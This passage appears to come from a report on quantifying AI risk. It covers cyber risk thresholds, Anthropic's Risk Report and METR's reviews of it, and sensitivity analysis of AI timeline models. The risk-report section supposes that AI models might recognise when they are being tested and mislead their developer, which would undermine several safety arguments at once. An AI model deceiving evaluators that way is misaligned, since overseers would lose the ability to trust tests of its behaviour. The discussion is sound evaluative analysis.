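Either approach requires somebody to set a limit on risk, and AI companies rarely do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the cyber thresholds in companies' safety policies. Most are yes-or-no tests of capability that use undefined terms such as "meaningful" or "significant" help. A few contain numbers. The AI company Magic's threshold includes a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's costs, and xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An early draft of OpenAI's policy proposed a doubling of an attacker's productivity as a threshold, but OpenAI later dropped that threshold.

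Aviation has explicit limits on risk. Murray and colleagues report that US rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once per 114,155 years of continuous flight. Regulators can compare such a limit with long records of flights and component failures, but very few AI incidents have been recorded for a similar comparison.

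Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks as a replacement for yes-or-no tests. For example, suppose that before a test there is a 30% chance that an AI has some dangerous capability. The test detects the capability 80% of the time when it is there, and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it isn't. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the AI has the capability is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 8.7\%$$

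A yes-or-no rule would treat this AI as safe. If the capability would cause $800 million of damage a year, the expected damage is about $70 million, which is within a limit of $80 million. But if the test misses the capability 40% of the time instead of 20%, the probability that the AI has it rises to 16% and the expected damage to $128 million, which is over the limit. Jackson and colleagues warn that tests often underestimate what determined attackers can do with an AI and their existing tools, so the miss rate should also be given as a range.

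They prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say usually needs established historical data. The comparison is misleading because a network records which quantities depend on which, while a simulation calculates the results. The cyber model uses both, with expert estimates in place of historical data.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their proposal. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts often disagree, and security industry reports may exaggerate threats that help to sell the industry's products. Somebody also has to keep the network up to date. Even a perfect network would not show how much risk is acceptable, which they call a question for society.

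### A conclusion based on limited capability

In practice, decisions about the most capable AIs still depend largely on judgements expressed in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) partly covers the risk that its AIs are misaligned, meaning that they act on goals their developers did not intend. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice "very unlikely", and says Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a resulting catastrophe.

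Two readers could agree with every sentence in the report and still disagree widely about the risk, because these phrases are imprecise. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 75% gets a 0.25% chance of misalignment that Anthropic's precautions would not contain. A reader who takes them to mean 10% and 55% gets 4.5%, which is 18 times as high.

The judgement "very unlikely" rests on four arguments, which cover earlier AIs, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current AIs and tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion if their errors are at least partly independent. Combining them would add much less if, for example, AIs had recognised that they were being tested and misled Anthropic in ways that affected several of the arguments.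 Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its report, that AIs may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the AIs' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

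An argument from limited capability can be sound even when little else is known. Suppose a catastrophe requires an AI that is misaligned and capable of causing one, and safeguards that fail. If the chance that the AI is capable is at most 1%, the total risk is at most 1%, whatever the other probabilities are. But if a later AI has a 20% chance of being capable, the same argument only limits the risk to 20%. To bring that limit down to 1%, the developer would have to show that the chance that a capable AI is misaligned and its safeguards fail is at most 5%. That requires the kind of evidence on alignment and safeguards that Jurkovic and colleagues found too weak.

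The argument also needs tests that can still measure capability. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, says that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also says Anthropic is less sure of its "low" rating for automated research, the risk that AI takes over research and development, because its best tests for that risk had become too easy for its newest AIs.

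METR has reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research twice. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion of "very low" risk. METR had much more access to Anthropic's data when it reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the AIs of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

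Any such conclusion can go out of date quickly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, and that companies rarely make structured claims that outsiders could check. METR published its second review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it describes. With a doubling time of 131 days, the best time horizon would have grown by about 80% over those 113 days.

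## Local sensitivity analysis: changing one assumption at a time

Many of the calculations so far changed one input, such as the doubling time or the number of attackers, and kept the rest the same. This method, called local sensitivity analysis, measures how much the output changes when one input moves away from a reference value. It helps an analyst find the fixed assumptions that most need to be replaced with a range of values.

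### Derivatives, elasticities and ranges

In the worked example, the time to a target was $t = d\,(k - \log_2 f)$, where $d$ is the doubling time, $k$ the number of doublings to the target and $f$ the transfer factor. The reference values of 4 months, 3 doublings and 1 gave 12 months. The simplest local measure is the derivative, as in the first-order formula:

$$\frac{\partial t}{\partial d} = k - \log_2 f = 3, \qquad \frac{\partial t}{\partial k} = d = 4, \qquad \frac{\partial t}{\partial \log_2 f} = -d = -4$$

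If the model is a program rather than a formula, the analyst runs it with the input slightly above and slightly below its reference value, then divides the difference in the output by the difference in the input.

Derivatives depend on the units. If we counted tenfold increases in the horizon instead of doublings, the derivative for $k$ would be 13 instead of 4, although the forecast would be the same. The elasticity avoids this problem by using percentages. It is the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input $x$:

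$$\text{elasticity} = \frac{\partial t}{\partial x} \times \frac{x}{t}$$

It equals 1 for both $d$ and $k$, and −0.48 for $f$. By this measure the transfer factor matters least, but the measure ignores how uncertain each input is, and the transfer factor could easily be wrong by a factor of 4. A one-at-a-time range plot accounts for that uncertainty. The analyst moves each input across its plausible range, draws a bar for the resulting range of the output, and puts the longest bar at the top. The table gives the bars for two reference points, moving each input one standard deviation either way.

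| Input | Range | Months to a target 3 doublings away | Months to a target 14 doublings away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer factor | 4 to ¼ | 4 to 20 | 48 to 64 |
| Doublings to the target | 1 fewer to 1 more | 8 to 16 | 52 to 60 |
| Doubling time | 3 to 5 months | 9 to 15 | 42 to 70 |

For the near target, the transfer factor has the longest bar and the doubling time the shortest, but for the distant target the doubling time has by far the longest. Changing one input can also reorder the others. If the transfer factor is ¼, for example, the near target is 5 doublings away in real use, and the doubling time then matters more than the number of doublings. A ranking of assumptions is therefore valid only near the reference point used to calculate it.

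### Break-even values and leave-one-out refits

A break-even value is the value of an input at which the decision changes. The developer who started from 320 minutes predicted that AI would reach a 167-hour horizon in 650 days, and would drop the stronger safeguards if that prediction rose above 913 days. The prediction reaches 913 days if the doubling time is 184 days, 40% longer than the 131 days assumed. If the doubling time stays at 131 days, AI would have to need two more doublings to reach the threshold. That would require a starting horizon of 80 minutes instead of 320, a transfer factor of ¼ instead of 1, or a threshold of 668 hours instead of 167.

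The analyst must then judge whether each break-even value is plausible. A horizon of 80 minutes is far below METR's interval of 170 to 729 minutes. A doubling time of 184 days is above the interval for the trend since 2023 but below METR's figure for the trend since 2019. A transfer factor of ¼ is quite plausible, since maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the tests, and halving a 60% success rate can shrink the horizon by a factor of 8. The developer should therefore study the transfer factor and the trend before measuring the horizon more precisely.

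The result can also depend on individual data points. To check this, the analyst can use leave-one-out refitting, which means dropping one observation at a time and repeating the fit with the rest. The trend line through all six AIs had a doubling time of 137 days. The doubling time falls to 112 days without the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and rises to 151 without the November 2023 version. Dropping any one of the four later AIs gives 136 to 140 days. No single omission reverses the developer's decision, because even 151 days is below the break-even value of 184. But the two oldest AIs affect the estimate most, so they deserve the most careful measurement.

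### The accelerating trend in AI 2027

Local tests played a large part in a public dispute over *AI 2027*. This scenario, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent within about three years. A supporting model predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply.

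The simpler version of the model extended METR's trend in 80% horizons. It started from 15 minutes and counted the doublings needed to reach a threshold, which Eli Lifland set at 10 years and another forecaster set at 1.5 months. The first doubling took about 4.5 months. In 45% of simulation runs, each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Most of the other runs kept the doubling time constant. The model then shortened the predicted time to the threshold to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

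The accelerating runs depend heavily on one number. Let $g$ be the ratio of each doubling's length to the length of the one before, here 0.9. The time for $n$ doublings is then

$$t_n = d\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{n-1}) = d\,\frac{1 - g^n}{1 - g}$$

As $n$ grows, $g^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $d/(1-g)$, which is $4.5/0.1 = 45$ months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months, so AI reaches any threshold by then, whatever its starting horizon.

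The pseudonymous physicist titotal derived this limit in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) and objected that the published simulation used no range of values for either $g$ or the starting horizon. Changing one at a time in the formula shows that the two affect the result unequally. This test uses Lifland's 10-year threshold, at 2,000 working hours a year, and leaves out the speed-up of research.

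| Input changed | New value | Months to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37 |
| Starting horizon | 7.5 minutes | 38 |
| Starting horizon | 15 nanoseconds | 45 |
| Threshold | 1.5 months | 29 |
| First doubling time | 2.5 or 9 months | 21 or 74 |
| Ratio $g$ | 0.85 or 0.95 | 28 or 51 |
| Ratio $g$ | 1 (no acceleration) | 73 |

Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the date by only 8 months, whereas it would add more than 13 years if the doubling time were constant. A Reddit user tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, and titotal reports that the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035 because the other runs did not accelerate. The accelerating term therefore largely determined the early dates, which had attracted the attention, but not the whole distribution.

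AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the mathematics but objects to the test. If doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, an AI with a shorter horizon should have a longer doubling time. Changing the horizon alone combines a weak AI with the fast progress of a stronger one. For a starting horizon of 7.5 minutes, the first doubling should take 4.5/0.9 = 5 months, so the predicted date moves by 5 months instead of less than one.

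This objection to the nanosecond test is sound, and it applies to local analysis in general, because changing only one of two linked inputs can produce a scenario that nobody believes. But it doesn't justify leaving $g$ without a range. The AI Futures Project also replied that a range for the starting horizon would have made little difference. That is true in the original simulation, but mainly because the acceleration made the starting horizon almost irrelevant.

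The two sides disagree about whether doublings get easier. The AI Futures Project argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never produce. It also argues that tasks of 1,000 and 2,000 years need much the same skills in planning and correcting mistakes, while tasks of one and two minutes depend more on specialised knowledge. titotal thinks doublings are more likely to get harder, because AIs have fewer examples of long tasks to learn from and because longer tasks can require more expertise. An amateur with tutorials can do a week-long programming job, but a year-long one takes years of experience.

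Even if the arguments for acceleration are right, they don't determine the value of $g$. Lifland estimated how much easier later doublings would be before working out what $g$ his answers implied. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks implied a $g$ of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years implied about 0.7. If each value is used for the whole range, the formula above gives 45 months for the first and 15 months for the second. The 15-month result is an extreme case because its $g$ came only from long tasks, but one forecaster's intuitions still cover a wider range than the table allows for $g$ below 1.

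### From time horizon to automated coding

The successor to this model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), came out in December. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. Comments by its developers under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the announcement, explain how it gets from time horizons to a date:

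1. It restates METR's trend in terms of effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the amount of computing power that developers would need to match an AI's performance using today's training methods, so it rises with both better hardware and better software.
2. It extends the trend until the horizon reaches the level that a forecaster thinks an automated coder needs. For Lifland this is about 125 years. Each doubling of the horizon takes $g$ times as much growth in effective compute as the one before, measured in orders of magnitude. Lifland's median for $g$ is 0.92.
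3. The effective compute at that point becomes the requirement for an automated coder. The model draws an S-curve for the share of coding that AI can do, which reaches 100% at the requirement and matches an estimate of today's uplift at the lower end.
4. Human and automated coding, computing power for experiments and "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, together determine how fast software improves.
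5. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, which automates more coding and speeds up research again. The automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches the requirement.

The horizon therefore affects the date mainly by setting the requirement in the third step, and that requirement depends strongly on $g$. Going from an 80% horizon of 40 minutes to one of 125 working years takes 18.5 doublings. The total growth needed is 18.5 times that of the first doubling if $g$ is 1, but only 9.8 times if $g$ is 0.92. At an initial pace of 5.5 months per doubling, the difference is four years.

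In the full model it can be much more than four years, because growth in computing power and staff is assumed to slow down, and any extra requirement has to be met in the slower years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) reports that changing $g$ alone could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, though it does not list the settings behind the two dates. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one of the developers raised $g$ to 0.99 on the model's website and got January 2040. Raising the initial doubling time to 9.5 months instead gave almost the same date, December 2039.

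Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, got a smaller effect. With his settings, replacing the accelerating trend with an exponential one delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. This is probably partly because he requires a shorter horizon. A threshold of one month instead of 125 years is only 8 doublings away from 40 minutes, so changing $g$ from 0.92 to 1 adds less than a year at 5.5 months per doubling.

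Nobody can currently measure $g$ well. The longest tasks in the METR suite behind these forecasts took 30 hours, and most of the doublings needed to reach 125 years are far beyond that. Unless other evidence shows how close AI is to automating research, 2028 to the 2040s is therefore a fair summary of this model's forecast when $g$ is unknown.

### METR's model with eight parameters

METR built its simpler model partly to avoid this dependence. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and METR's has eight and does not use time horizons. It predicts when AI will automate 99% of the work in AI research and development, from two equations:

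$$S'(t) = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f(t) = \sigma\big(v\,(\ln (CS) - \ln E)\big)$$

Here $S$ is the efficiency of AI software, $L$ is human labour, $C$ is computing power, and $f$ is now the share of research tasks that AI can do. In the first equation, people work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI does half of the tasks, each remaining one gets twice as much human labour. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ determine how much more progress comes from extra labour and compute. With $\alpha = 0.25$, automating 99% of the tasks gives each remaining task 100 times as much labour but makes research only 3.2 times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets more efficient. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and software becomes 100 times as efficient, keeping up the same percentage growth takes 10 times as much research.

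The second equation turns effective compute, $CS$, into automation. The function $\sigma$ is an S-curve from 0 to 1, and $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. A larger $1/v$ makes automation rise more slowly, because effective compute has to grow by a factor of $e^{1/v}$ to take automation from 50% to 73%.

METR's note gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in its summary and mid-2032 in a later passage. The median date is most sensitive to $\beta$ and $1/v$, and higher values of either delay it. The other parameters have modest effects.

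A rough calculation shows how much $1/v$ matters. METR assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If AI could then do a third of the tasks and growth stayed at that pace, reaching 99% automation would take 3.1 years with $1/v$ at 1.5, the bottom of METR's range, and 8.7 years with $1/v$ at 4.2, the top. Raising the starting share from 25% to 50%, with $1/v$ in the middle of its range, shortens that time by only 1.2 years.

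In the note, the median date falls in 2036 or later if $1/v$ is above 3.6, but it is still 2034 with $\beta$ at 0.9, near the top of its range. Since 3.6 is inside METR's range for $1/v$, a high $1/v$ is enough by these figures to move the median to 2036 or later, although METR concludes that both parameters would have to be high for automation to come after 2036. If the probability distribution for $1/v$ peaks in the middle of METR's range, there is about a 10% chance of a value above 3.6. With the range of 2.1 to 4.2 that METR's David Rein prefers, the chance is about 16%.

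METR takes the results as a sign that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. The two models give similar central dates even though they don't both rely on horizons, which is some reassurance. But they predict different milestones, and METR's projection of computing power after 2030 is modeled on the one in the AI Futures Model, so an unexpected shortage of chips would make both predictions too early.

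### How METR's plot differs from a strict test

For its sensitivity plot, METR varies one parameter, draws the other seven at random from their ranges, and shows the median date for each value of the first. A strict one-at-a-time test would fix the other seven at their central values, so its result would depend on that single reference point.

The release decision in the worked example shows the advantage of drawing other assumptions at random instead of fixing them. Releasing does harm only if AI reaches the target within 6 months. A strict test, with the target fixed at 3 doublings away and the transfer factor at 1, misses the effect of the doubling time on this risk. Raising the doubling time from 3 to 5 months moves the arrival date from 9 months to 15, so the predicted harm is zero throughout. If the analyst instead draws the number of doublings at random, with a mean of 3 and a standard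 deviation of 1, the target may be close enough to reach within 6 months. The probability of that falls from 16% to 4% as the doubling time rises from 3 to 5 months.

A plot of medians can still hide how parameters interact. If a high $\beta$ delayed the date by six years when $1/v$ was high and by one year otherwise, the plot would show only one curve for $\beta$. It also cannot show how widely the dates spread around each median. METR's method is partway to global sensitivity analysis because it varies all the parameters at once but plots the results for one at a time.

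### What single changes miss

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the formula for the AI 2027 model, raising the first doubling time from 4.5 to 9 months adds 37 months when $g$ is 0.9 and 73 months when $g$ is 1. A single test at 0.9 would show only the smaller effect. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the developer reported that raising the required horizon alone, even to the slider's maximum, did not push the date to 2040. Also raising $g$ to 0.95 gave July 2038, and then setting the doubling time to 6 months gave August 2040.

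A threshold just outside the tested range can also go unnoticed. The second version of the AI 2027 model began by estimating when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, which is about 1.5. The forecasters fitted an S-curve with a ceiling of 2.0, and the date hardly changed when they tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25. As titotal points out, all of these ceilings are above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach the human score. The AI Futures Project replied that its claim applied only to the range it tested, and that its ceiling was a judgement about the highest achievable score.

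That test had another weakness. Each forecaster used the S-curve as a guide but entered the date into the simulation by hand, so changing the ceiling could not have affected the published results unless a forecaster also revised the date.

The most serious gap in this method is that it doesn't test assumptions nobody listed as parameters. The original AI 2027 program calculated how much AI would speed up research at each stage between 2025 and the superhuman coder. With Lifland's values, the speed-up was 1.1-fold at the start and 8.5-fold at the end, and the program used their geometric mean, 3.06, for the halfway point. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a halfway speed-up of only 1.87. Testing different start and end values would not have exposed the error, because it was in the interpolation formula. titotal found it by running the model backwards,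 which implied that AI had slowed research in 2022. Correcting the formula alone delayed the median date by nine months.

The AI Futures Project says it had not realised that the old model also assumed software would not get harder to improve. In the new model, adding diminishing returns and a smaller speed-up from early AIs delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about two years, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need delayed it by about one more. The old model had no slider for either change.

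An analyst can look for such assumptions by listing formulas as well as numbers, and replacing each formula with another that fits the same past data. titotal did this with two accelerating three-parameter curves. They fitted METR's data almost equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

### Few runs and a readable result

Local analysis requires few model runs. Testing a low and a high value for each of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters takes 67 runs, including one with every parameter at its reference value. Testing every combination of low, reference and high values would take more than 5 quadrillion runs.

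The results are also easy to understand and challenge. Someone who knows no statistics can see that an explanation is needed when a forecast barely changes after the starting horizon is cut from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. Changing one line of a settings file showed how strongly the accelerating term controlled the early dates. This was hard to see in the smooth distribution from the published simulation, which varied many other inputs together. Because the simulation held $g$ fixed, no analysis of that distribution could have attributed any of its spread to $g$.

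It makes sense to start by changing one input at a time, trying some extreme values and including some inputs that the simulation holds fixed. If changing one input can reverse the decision, that input needs better evidence or a range that reflects its uncertainty. The analyst can then change the few most influential inputs in pairs. Four inputs make only six pairs, one of which might be the developer's starting horizon and doubling time.

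## Global sensitivity analysis: varying all assumptions together

Testing inputs in pairs reveals some interactions, but a forecast can also depend on three or more inputs being high at the same time. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together over their ranges and divides the spread of the output among those inputs.

One-at-a-time tests miss most combinations of inputs. If three inputs each have a range, the possible combinations fill a cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of a face but never a corner. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) points out that every tested point lies within the sphere that just fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube for three inputs, 0.25% for ten, and less than one part in a quadrillion for the 33 parameters of the AI Futures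 Model.

The missing corners matter only if the inputs interact, which they don't in a linear model. But few models are clearly linear. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found 57 that had changed one input at a time in a nonlinear model. In another 125, the method or the model's linearity was unclear. The share of flawed papers is therefore between 20% (if all the unclear ones were sound) and 65% (if none were).

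### First-order and total Sobol indices

The usual global measure is the Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an output $y$ and an input $x_i$, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, define two versions:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[y \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

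Here $x_{\sim i}$ means all the inputs except $x_i$. The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned $x_i$ exactly. The total index $T_i$ is the share that would remain, on average, if we learned $x_{\sim i}$ exactly. It includes every interaction involving $x_i$, so it is never smaller than $S_i$ when the inputs are independent.

In the worked example, the time to a target was the doubling time $d$ multiplied by the number of doublings needed, $k$. The variance of 26 consisted of 16 from $k$, 9 from $d$ and 1 from their interaction. The first-order indices are therefore 0.62 for $k$ and 0.35 for $d$, and the interaction accounts for 0.04 (the three don't sum to exactly 1 because of rounding). When the transfer factor $f$ also has a range, the variance rises to 94, and $f$ alone accounts for 64 of it.

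| Input | First-order, $f$ fixed | Total, $f$ fixed | First-order, $f$ varied | Total, $f$ varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Doubling time | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Transfer factor | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

An input that the analyst holds fixed contributes nothing to the variance, so its index is zero. The analysis with $f$ fixed correctly ranks the doublings above the doubling time, and its indices account for all of the variance it calculated, so a reader could not tell from those results that the most important input is missing.

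An analyst choosing what to measure next should pick the input with the highest first-order index. Before fixing an input to simplify the model, the analyst should check that its total index is close to zero, because an input with a first-order index of zero can still affect the output by interacting with other inputs. For example, if the target were on average 0 doublings away instead of 3, a longer doubling time $d$ would delay the target in some runs and move it further into the past in others. These effects would cancel on average, so $d$ would have a first-order index of 0 but a total index of 0.06.

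### Estimating the indices from model runs

Most models are too complicated for this calculation by hand, so analysts estimate the indices by sampling. The method that Puy and colleagues describe uses two tables of random inputs:

1. Draw $N$ random sets of inputs and put them in the rows of a table $A$. Draw another $N$ sets for a table $B$.
2. For each input $i$, copy $A$ and replace its column $i$ with the same column from $B$. Call this table $A^{(i)}$.
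3. Run the model on every row of every table.

A row of $A^{(i)}$ differs from the same row of $A$ only in input $i$, so the differences between their outputs give the total index. It shares only input $i$ with the same row of $B$. The more their outputs rise and fall together, the higher the first-order index. With $V$ for the variance of the output, two common estimates are

$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{NV}\sum_{v=1}^{N} f(B)_v\big[f(A^{(i)})_v - f(A)_v\big], \qquad T_i \approx \frac{1}{2NV}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\big[f(A)_v - f(A^{(i)})_v\big]^2$$

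where $f(A)_v$ is the model's output for row $v$ of table $A$. With $n$ inputs there are $n + 2$ tables, which take $N(n+2)$ runs. If $N$ is 1,000, the three inputs of the worked example need 5,000 runs and the 33 of the AI Futures Model need 35,000, compared with 67 for the one-at-a-time test of low and high values.

If each run is slow, analysts often start with Morris screening. The program picks a random starting point, changes the inputs one after another, and records how much each change moves the output, then repeats this from other starting points. For each input, the analyst calculates the average size of the effect and its standard deviation. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) explains how to use these two numbers to sort the inputs into three groups: those with negligible effects, large effects that are the same everywhere, and large effects that vary. In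 the worked example with $f$ fixed, one more month per doubling adds 3 months on average, with a standard deviation of 1 month because the effect depends on the number of doublings.

A basic Morris screening of 33 inputs from ten starting points takes only 340 runs. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) puts a full variance analysis of 12 inputs at 14,000 runs or more, about a hundred times as many as a basic Morris screening. But with so few starting points, the screening can miss an input that matters only in part of its range. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a version that reduces this risk by adding starting points for the inputs that seem unimportant.

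### Six inputs to an intelligence explosion

Published AI forecasts seldom include Sobol indices, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does. The paper examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating if computing hardware and the number of human researchers stopped growing. Better AI would speed up AI research, but new ideas also get harder to find, so each round of progress has to speed up research enough to make up for the next round being harder.

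In the model, this requires two things. Efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, has to grow faster than research effort. AI also has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people don't hold up the rest. In symbols, the two conditions are

$$\frac{g_e}{g_r} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{a\,s\,g_h}{(1-\epsilon)\,g_r} > 1$$

The table describes the six inputs and gives their distributions and first-order indices. Growth rates are in natural log units per year, so 0.92 means growth by a factor of 2.5 a year.

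| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, $g_e$ | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Log-normal | 0.45 |
| Growth of research staff, $g_r$ | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Log-uniform | 0.11 |
| How fast longer tasks become rarer, $a$ | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Log-uniform | 0.02 |
| How well AI work can replace human work, $\epsilon$ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Uniform | 0.02 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software, $s$ | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Uniform | 0.01 |
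| Time horizon growth, $g_h$ | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | Log-normal | 0.00 |

The outcome is 1 if a draw meets both conditions and 0 otherwise. Of 200,000 draws, 49% met both conditions and so led to an explosion, 37% met only the capability condition, 7% met only the efficiency condition, and 7% met neither. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input distributions chosen to cover the published evidence.

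The six indices add up to 0.61, so interactions account for the other 0.39. Interactions are common with yes-or-no outcomes. Slower staff growth, for example, changes the outcome only if efficiency growth is already close to the required rate. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24% of the variance, so efficiency growth has a total index of 0.76. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

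### Other ranges for the same six inputs

The indices depend on the ranges as well as the model, and the ranges are judgements. For efficiency growth, Tadepalli pooled four published estimates. The one based on the falling price of running open AI models at a fixed test score is 1.17 and gets half the weight. The other three are 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, and each gets a sixth. The pooled distribution is centred on the weighted average of the estimates, and its width is the weighted average of their widths.

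The disagreement between the four estimates therefore adds nothing to the width of the pooled distribution. On a log scale, 0.09 lies 5.8 standard deviations below the centre, so a rate that low has a chance of only a few in a billion under the pooled distribution. One way to include the disagreement is to pick one of the four estimates at random in each run, according to its weight, and draw from that estimate's distribution. By a rough recalculation, this raises the index for efficiency growth from 0.45 to 0.54 and leaves the share of explosions at about half.

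Efficiency growth's rank as the largest contributor to the spread of the efficiency ratio is quite secure. Its standard deviation is a factor of 1.5 either way, and would have to shrink to a factor of about 1.2 before staff growth contributed as much. The share of draws that lead to an explosion is much less secure. Using only one of the four estimates, it would be about 64% for 1.17, 58% for 0.99, 49% for 0.92 and zero for 0.09. With 0.09, every draw has the same outcome, so there is no variance to divide and the indices are undefined.

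Growth in time horizons has an index of 0.00, partly because most draws meet the capability condition easily and partly because the range tested for growth is narrow, covering METR's interval for the trend since 2023. An index near zero shows only that an input hardly matters within the range tested. If horizons instead doubled every 196 days, as in the trend since 2019, the share of explosions would fall from 49% to roughly 40%.

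Fixing the rate of efficiency growth at 0.92 would have changed the paper's conclusion. The rate's index would be zero, and staff growth would rank first with an index of about 0.77. The paper would then have recommended better data on hiring. The model may already have a similar gap. Tadepalli acknowledges that it leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, possibly one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion, so the analysis can't calculate an index for computing power.

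### Linked inputs, infinite averages and model form

Sobol indices divide the variance into shares only if the inputs are independent. Suppose the errors in $d$ and $k$ have a correlation of 0.5. Learning $k$ then also gives information about $d$, and vice versa. By the first-order formula, learning $k$ would remove 82% of the variance and learning $d$ would remove 68%, which adds up to 150%. Each number is still correct for the variance that learning that input would remove, but the two are no longer shares of the total.

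Tadepalli drew the six inputs independently because they come from unrelated data, but the quantities may still be linked. Faster algorithmic progress, for example, would probably raise both efficiency growth and the software share of horizon growth. An analyst can handle such links by making the shared cause a separate input, as with METR's human times, or by calculating one sensitivity index for the linked inputs as a group.

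Variance can also be the wrong measure of uncertainty. Puy and colleagues caution that it may describe the output poorly when the distribution is very lopsided or has several peaks. In some models of explosive growth, the variance doesn't exist. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a series of randomly timed improvements. Whether growth explodes depends on an exponent, and the closer the exponent is to its critical value, the longer the wait. If the exponent can be arbitrarily close to that value, the average wait is infinite even when an explosion is certain, so the variance and Sobol indices of the explosion date are undefined. A yes-or-no outcome like Tadepalli's avoids this problem because its variance is at most a quarter.

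All the indices so far come from a single set of equations. To include structural uncertainty, the analyst can add a switch that picks one of several equations at random in each run, and calculate an index for the switch as for any other input. The shares of variance calculated earlier for the shape of the capability trend (47% for a one-month horizon and 62% for a 125-year one) were first-order indices of such a switch.

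### Sensitivity auditing

Someone also has to check whether the analyst's ranges and alternatives are reasonable. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, call this wider check sensitivity auditing and give seven rules for models that inform policy. The auditor should ask whether the model serves mainly to persuade, hunt for hidden assumptions, and look for ranges that were made too narrow in order to get a usable answer. Analysts should find the sensitive assumptions before their critics do, make the model available to others, and answer the right question. The last rule is to run one analysis of the whole chain instead of a separate one for each part.

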